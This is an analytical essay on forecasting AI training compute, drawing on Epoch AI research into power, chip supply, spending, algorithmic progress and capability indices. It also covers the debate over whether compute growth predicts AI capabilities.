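Epoch concluded that runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible, and that power would be the first constraint. It based its power estimate on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on a cluster that needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger. Epoch expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, shorter number formats to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long as Llama's. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama, or 6 gigawatts. Epoch thought a single campus could have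 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030.

This answers the objection, but it supports a slower rate than the current headline. Epoch AI has listed xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Compute has to grow only 3.3x per year from there to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by mid-2030. At 5x per year it would reach 1.6 × 10³⁰, eight times what Epoch judged likely to be feasible, though still within its ranges for power and chips. The analysis also covered only what was technically possible, not whether anyone would invest the hundreds of billions of dollars required.

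Training runs can't keep getting longer either. Epoch AI found that the training time of leading language models had grown 1.4x per year since 2020. Instead of training for more than about nine months, a developer would do better to start later with improved chips and algorithms. On the current trend, runs will reach that length in about 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029. If everything else kept growing at the same pace, the end of this trend would reduce growth in compute from 5x to about 3.6x per year. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips.

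In September 2025 two of Epoch's own researchers, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho, predicted that growth in computing power would slow. They argued in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* that investors won't commit a trillion dollars at once, but will fund one expansion and see what it earns before deciding on the next. Each expansion also takes longer than the last. A company can rent a few hundred chips almost immediately, but buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, building a new data centre takes one to two years, and building a new chip factory takes four to five. Edelman and Ho estimated that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait, which would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035.

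Their forecast is about a company's total stock of compute. They thought training compute could still grow 5x per year for another one to two years if companies devoted more of their stock to training. Builders can also beat the usual schedule, as xAI did when it completed its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. Around the same time, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* concluded that compute, investment and energy would probably all keep growing exponentially to 2030. So Epoch has no single position on when exponential growth will slow.

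### Outgrowing the supply of chips

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that diverging trends are a sign of uncertainty, so it is useful to check one trend against another. On Epoch AI's dashboard, for example, training compute for leading language models grows 5x per year, but the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown only 2.5x per year since 2024.

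Both can be true for years, as long as the largest training run uses a small share of the world's chips. If sales keep growing 2.5x per year, the total stock will soon grow at about the same rate, and the share used by the largest run will double every year. The time until that share reaches a ceiling is:

**years = log₂(ceiling ÷ current share)**

Josh You estimated that the chips operating at the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 16 million Nvidia H100s. In 100 days at 40% utilisation, they could perform about 5.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and a training run the size of Grok 4 would use about 1% of that. If one run can use at most a quarter of the world's chips, training compute can keep growing faster than the chips' total computing power for nearly five years. It was already growing faster before then, as Epoch AI found that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown only about 2.3x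 per year since 2019.

AI developers may hit a limit on compute growth sooner. Josh You estimated that Anthropic and OpenAI together had 15-20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. In his illustration, they start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. Their share then doubles in 2.5 years and reaches about 80% within five. If the world's total grows only 2.5x per year, their share reaches 80% in about three years. After that, their compute can't grow faster than the chip supply. He calculated that growth of 4x per year would then require the industry's capital spending, perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, to more than double annually. He thought this feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

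Spending on AI compute has kept growing so far. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's was growing 4x per year and OpenAI's 3x.

In *Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 essay, Vladimir Nesov estimated how much compute growth would slow if spending stopped rising. The computing power of the largest training systems was growing about 3.55x per year, by his estimate, and their cost 2.35x. At that pace, such a system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030, which he thought nobody would pay unless AI had become a transformative commercial success. With spending flat, compute would grow only as fast as chips improve per dollar, about 1.4x per year. The 2,000-fold increase he expected between 2022 and 2028 would then take another 22 years to repeat. One commenter thought this too pessimistic and suggested 1.56x per year, because chip production would keep expanding and chipmakers'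 profit margins would shrink. Nesov replied that lower margins would shorten the 22 years by less than three.

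## Whether growth in training compute predicts capabilities

Most people who use Epoch's compute forecasts want to know what future models will be able to do. Sevilla and Roldán wrote in the conclusion of Epoch AI's May 2024 update, *Training compute of frontier AI models*, that compute "is the best predictor of broad AI capabilities we have". That could mean any of three things, listed from most to least supported by evidence: that models trained with more compute tend to score higher on tests, that the extra compute causes the higher scores, or that the compute trend shows when a particular ability will arrive.

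Epoch AI measures general ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixed it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, larger models within a family usually score higher. Meta released three versions of Llama 3.1 on one day in July 2024, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and they scored 115, 125 and 129. Since one company built all three at the same time, size is the most likely reason for the differences. Size and score are less closely linked across companies. Falcon-180B and Mistral 7B came out three weeks apart in 2023 and both scored 112, although Falcon has about 25 times as many parameters.

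On the causal claim, Epoch's researchers have tried to divide past progress between compute and better methods. Sevilla and Roldán credited larger scale with about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the previous decade. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu, Sevilla and colleagues used over 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text, and found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. According to Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), this amounts to a reduction in required compute of about 22,000 times, or 4.3 orders of magnitude, while the compute used grew by about seven orders of magnitude. Measured in orders of magnitude, compute therefore accounts for 62% of the combined gain,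 close to Sevilla and Roldán's two-thirds.

### Whether each gain costs more

Before Epoch existed, Ben Garfinkel argued in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* that the fast growth in compute OpenAI had estimated in 2018 was a reason to think very capable systems were further away, although such growth is usually taken as a sign that they are coming soon. If compute had been growing faster than people thought, he argued, then each unit of it had been producing less progress than they thought, and the growth would run into financial and physical limits sooner. In other fields, such as drug development, researchers treat rapidly rising inputs as a bad sign.

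The argument is easy to put in numbers:

**gain per tenfold increase in compute = yearly gain ÷ log₁₀ g**

Suppose some measure of ability rises 10 points per year. If compute grows 11.5x per year, as OpenAI estimated, each tenfold increase in compute corresponds to a gain of about 9 points. If compute grows 4x per year, as Sevilla and colleagues found in 2022, each tenfold increase corresponds to about 17 points. Epoch's slower growth rate therefore makes the returns on compute look better.

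In 2023, Lohn estimated the diminishing returns to training spending from OpenAI's published results on how well models of different sizes solved programming problems. Raising the training budget from $10 million to $100 million raised the success rate from about 65% to about 75%. He projected that a $1 billion model would reach only about 80% and a $1 trillion model about 90%. Part of this flattening occurs because a success rate can't exceed 100%, and going from 75% to 80% would still remove a fifth of the failures.

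The projection assumed that developers would change only scale, and it was already out of date when Lohn published it. Someone had set a record of 94.4% on the same problems by adapting GPT-4. Lohn pointed this out himself and concluded that ingenuity can beat large investments. Models have improved greatly since then, with the best ECI score rising from 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 162 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

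### How much comes from better methods

If ingenuity matters this much, a forecaster also needs to know how fast methods improve. The usual approach is to treat better methods as a multiplier:

**effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute**

Compute and methods improved together, which makes their effects hard to separate. If every model released in a given year had used the same amount of compute, nobody could separate them at all. In comments on *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a LessWrong post about an earlier study of this kind, one of the study's authors confirmed that the method relies on models that used unusual amounts of compute for their year.

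Whitfill (2025) pointed out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that even those models can mislead, because developers may choose how much compute to use according to how good their methods are. If developers with better methods also train larger models, some of the effect of their methods is attributed to compute and algorithmic progress is underestimated, while if they train smaller ones, it is overestimated. He directed this criticism at the study by Ho and colleagues. Anson Ho, its lead author, called it "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and accepted that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower. Using updated data, he also gives a much wider interval for the study's estimate of 3x per year, from 1.5x to 64x.

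Gundlach and colleagues tested the multiplier. They trained small language models, changed one component at a time and measured how much compute each change saved. Most changes cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the changes since the LSTM (the main type of language network before the Transformer) cut it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 expected from multiplying the separate savings. Adding published estimates for better data and other improvements brought the total to about 76, far below 22,000.

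They attribute most of the gap to compute savings that grow with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolating to the amounts of compute used in 2023, they find that the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. A 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between model size and training data cut it by another factor of 3.7, and all other changes by a factor of 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. The first two changes, whose benefits depend on scale, account for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale.

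In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) used this result to argue that the 8-month halving time is mostly an artefact of Epoch's method. He imagined developers switching from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018 and then changing nothing except scale until 2025. If the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew tenfold with scale, Epoch's method would report a further tenfold improvement in algorithms after 2018, even though the algorithms had not changed. In principle, comparing Transformers of the same size from different years would reveal the mistake. But a model that assumes one steady rate of improvement from 2012 to 2023 spreads the benefit of the switch over the whole period.

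The measured growth in efficiency therefore depends heavily on the baseline. In one example from Gundlach and colleagues, the efficiency of a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models grows 63% per year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers.

Ho largely accepted that the gains depend on scale, but objected to extrapolating to 10²³ FLOP from experiments that used at most 10¹⁸, and less than 10¹⁷ for the LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. Ho thinks improved training data explains much of the remaining progress. Some of that improvement depends on uncounted compute, because developers can train a small model on a large one's outputs without counting the compute used to train the large one.

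His own guess is that the compute needed for a given ability falls about 10x per year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the figure at 16x to 60x for 2023 to 2025. Such estimates can rest on very few models. Ho notes that GPT-5, released a month after Grok 4, matched it with about a fifth of the compute, which implies an absurd improvement of more than 200 million times per year.

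Much of this criticism weakens the case for steady algorithmic progress more than the case for compute. If the best methods pay off only at large scale, compute has caused more than the two-thirds of progress attributed to it. A guest post in Epoch's newsletter, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, adds that developers historically needed large amounts of compute to develop and test the most important methods. If so, a forecast that assumes compute growth will slow while algorithms keep improving at their historical rate would be too optimistic.

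### Why GPT-5 needed less compute

GPT-5 came out in August 2025, just over five months after GPT-4.5, and scored 150 on the ECI, compared with 138 for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains how OpenAI probably achieved the higher score with less compute. Until 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, as for the post-training that follows. Then they learned to use post-training to produce "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch estimated that the new post-training could replace about nine-tenths of the pretraining compute. In its example, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training performs as well as an older model with $200 million of pretraining.

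If post-training makes up 1% of total training compute, increasing it tenfold raises the total by only 9%. The gain in capability can still be large. DeepSeek-V3 scored 133 in December 2024, and R1, a reasoning model built from it, scored 140 less than a month later.

OpenAI could in theory have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch thought OpenAI lacked the time, training data and compute for experiments, and faced pressure from competitors. Epoch expected the reduction in compute to be temporary. By one estimate, developers were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at 1% of pretraining compute would match it in eight months, and any further increase would raise the total substantially. Epoch therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5.

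The models of the following year do not settle that prediction, but they weaken the link between the largest training runs and the best models. In July 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run. Grok 4 scored 147, and the best model had reached 162 by June 2026. Developers may have trained larger models without disclosing it. But Epoch had already noted in September 2025 that most leading models since GPT-4 had used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. At 5x per year, the largest training runs would have grown about 56-fold in the two and a half years since GPT-4.

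Training compute also leaves out the compute a model uses to answer questions, so a chart of training compute can't show progress that comes from using more compute to answer. Such compute matters more for reasoning models. OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of its models that use more compute to answer. GPT-5.5 scored 159 on the ECI and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 162, though their margins of error overlap. Five of the 13 reasoning models that set a new ECI record between September 2024 and June 2026 were Pro versions.

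### Faster progress on the same compute trend

Epoch found that the best ECI score rose 6 points per year among non-reasoning models and 14 points per year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Each figure is the slope of a line fitted to the models that set a record when they came out, 10 non-reasoning and 13 reasoning. Epoch estimates a single growth rate for training compute, 5x per year since 2020. At that rate, a tenfold increase in compute corresponded to a gain of about 9 ECI points before reasoning models appeared and 20 afterward.

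The compute trend gave no sign of the change. Extending the line for non-reasoning models to June 2026 would have given a best score of about 144. The actual best score was 162, which the old line would not have reached until 2029. Epoch's best defence is that scale made the new methods possible. Ho suggests that reasoning training would have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2. On that account, compute has a causal role, but forecasters still could not use the compute trend to predict when the next such method will arrive.

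The size of the acceleration is less certain than the two slopes suggest. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) compared eight kinds of curve on four measures of ability, fitting each curve to earlier results and checking its predictions against later ones. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three measures: the ECI, the length of tasks that models can complete (as measured by the evaluation group METR), and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best overall, but other curves also did well, so Epoch couldn't settle on a precise rate.

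The fourth measure, WeirdML, an index of unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration. It had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change hard to detect. But the other three measures lean heavily towards mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. Progress in other areas may not have sped up as much.

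Even the date of the change is unclear. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, put it in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. It estimated that growth rose from about 8 to about 15 points per year.

The faster pace may not last, since post-training compute cannot keep growing faster than total training compute for long. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x/year* includes a scenario in which the length of tasks that models can complete returns to its earlier, slower growth rate by the end of 2026. Growth in the ECI had not clearly slowed by September 2026. No model had beaten Claude Fable 5's June score, so the record was nearly three points below the trend line, but it was still within Epoch's 90% prediction interval.

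In November 2026 Epoch AI began calculating the index with a Bayesian model, which it said gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. The published slopes of 6 and 14 use data from before the switch. The change does not remove the index's other limits, such as developers training models to do well on particular benchmarks. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, an outside project, splits the score into four abilities and finds uneven progress. Models have passed every human group on scientific knowledge and reasoning, while human experts still lead on "fluid intelligence".

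High scores also don't guarantee that a model can do a job. In November 2026 Epoch tested six models on real tasks from its own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### Predicting particular abilities

Epoch has also tried to forecast when there will be enough compute for transformative AI, meaning AI that would drastically change the economy. Its Direct Approach starts from scaling laws, equations that relate a model's compute to its average error. Developers can fit such a law to small models and predict the error of a much larger one before they build it. *Now this is forecasting*, a post explaining the method, calls the approach direct because it predicts performance from measurements of AI systems. The best-known alternative, Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors model, relies on comparisons with the human brain.

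Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* estimates how much compute transformative AI would require, then projects algorithmic progress, investment, and the availability and cost of compute. It combines these to calculate the probability that developers will have enough compute in any given year.

The dispute over algorithms also affects this calculation. Gundlach and colleagues criticise forecasts that assume efficiency improves smoothly whatever the level of compute, and cite a 2025 economic model that Sevilla co-wrote as one example. If the Direct Approach projects algorithms independently of compute, it has the same weakness.

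A second difficulty is that a model's average error is an imperfect guide to its abilities. Lohn discussed this for scaling laws in general. A model that multiplies two numbers has to get every digit right, so a small improvement on each digit can turn frequent failure into frequent success. If a model gets each digit right 80% of the time, for example, it gets a whole ten-digit answer right only 11% of the time. At 95% per digit, it succeeds 60% of the time. Lohn thought forecasters might predict complex tasks by breaking them into simpler ones, but said this needed more research.

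Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argued in Epoch's own newsletter that extrapolating trends in AI's current capabilities works fairly well for tasks that AI can already do to some extent, but badly underestimates progress on the rest. He was mainly criticizing economists, including Daron Acemoglu, who had predicted that AI would add only 0.7% to economic output over ten years. As evidence, Erdil reproduced a 2016 list of what AI could do, which did not include programming, mathematics or image generation.

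Erdil's alternative starts from the human brain, which he estimates performs about 10²⁴ operations by the age of 30. The largest training runs have already used more compute than that, but developers lack an equally good learning algorithm. He assumes that finding one would take at most 10⁴⁵ FLOP, an upper limit on the useful computation in evolution, and that every tenfold increase in compute up to that limit is equally likely to be enough. If developers have used up to 10³⁰ FLOP so far and increase this 1,000-fold by 2030, they cover three of the remaining 15 orders of magnitude, which gives a 20% chance of success. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, then argues that the true chance is significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

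The answer depends heavily on his assumption that each tenfold increase in compute is equally likely to be enough, and there is little evidence for that assumption. It still requires a forecast of compute. If developers increased compute only 100-fold by 2030, the 20% would fall to about 13%.
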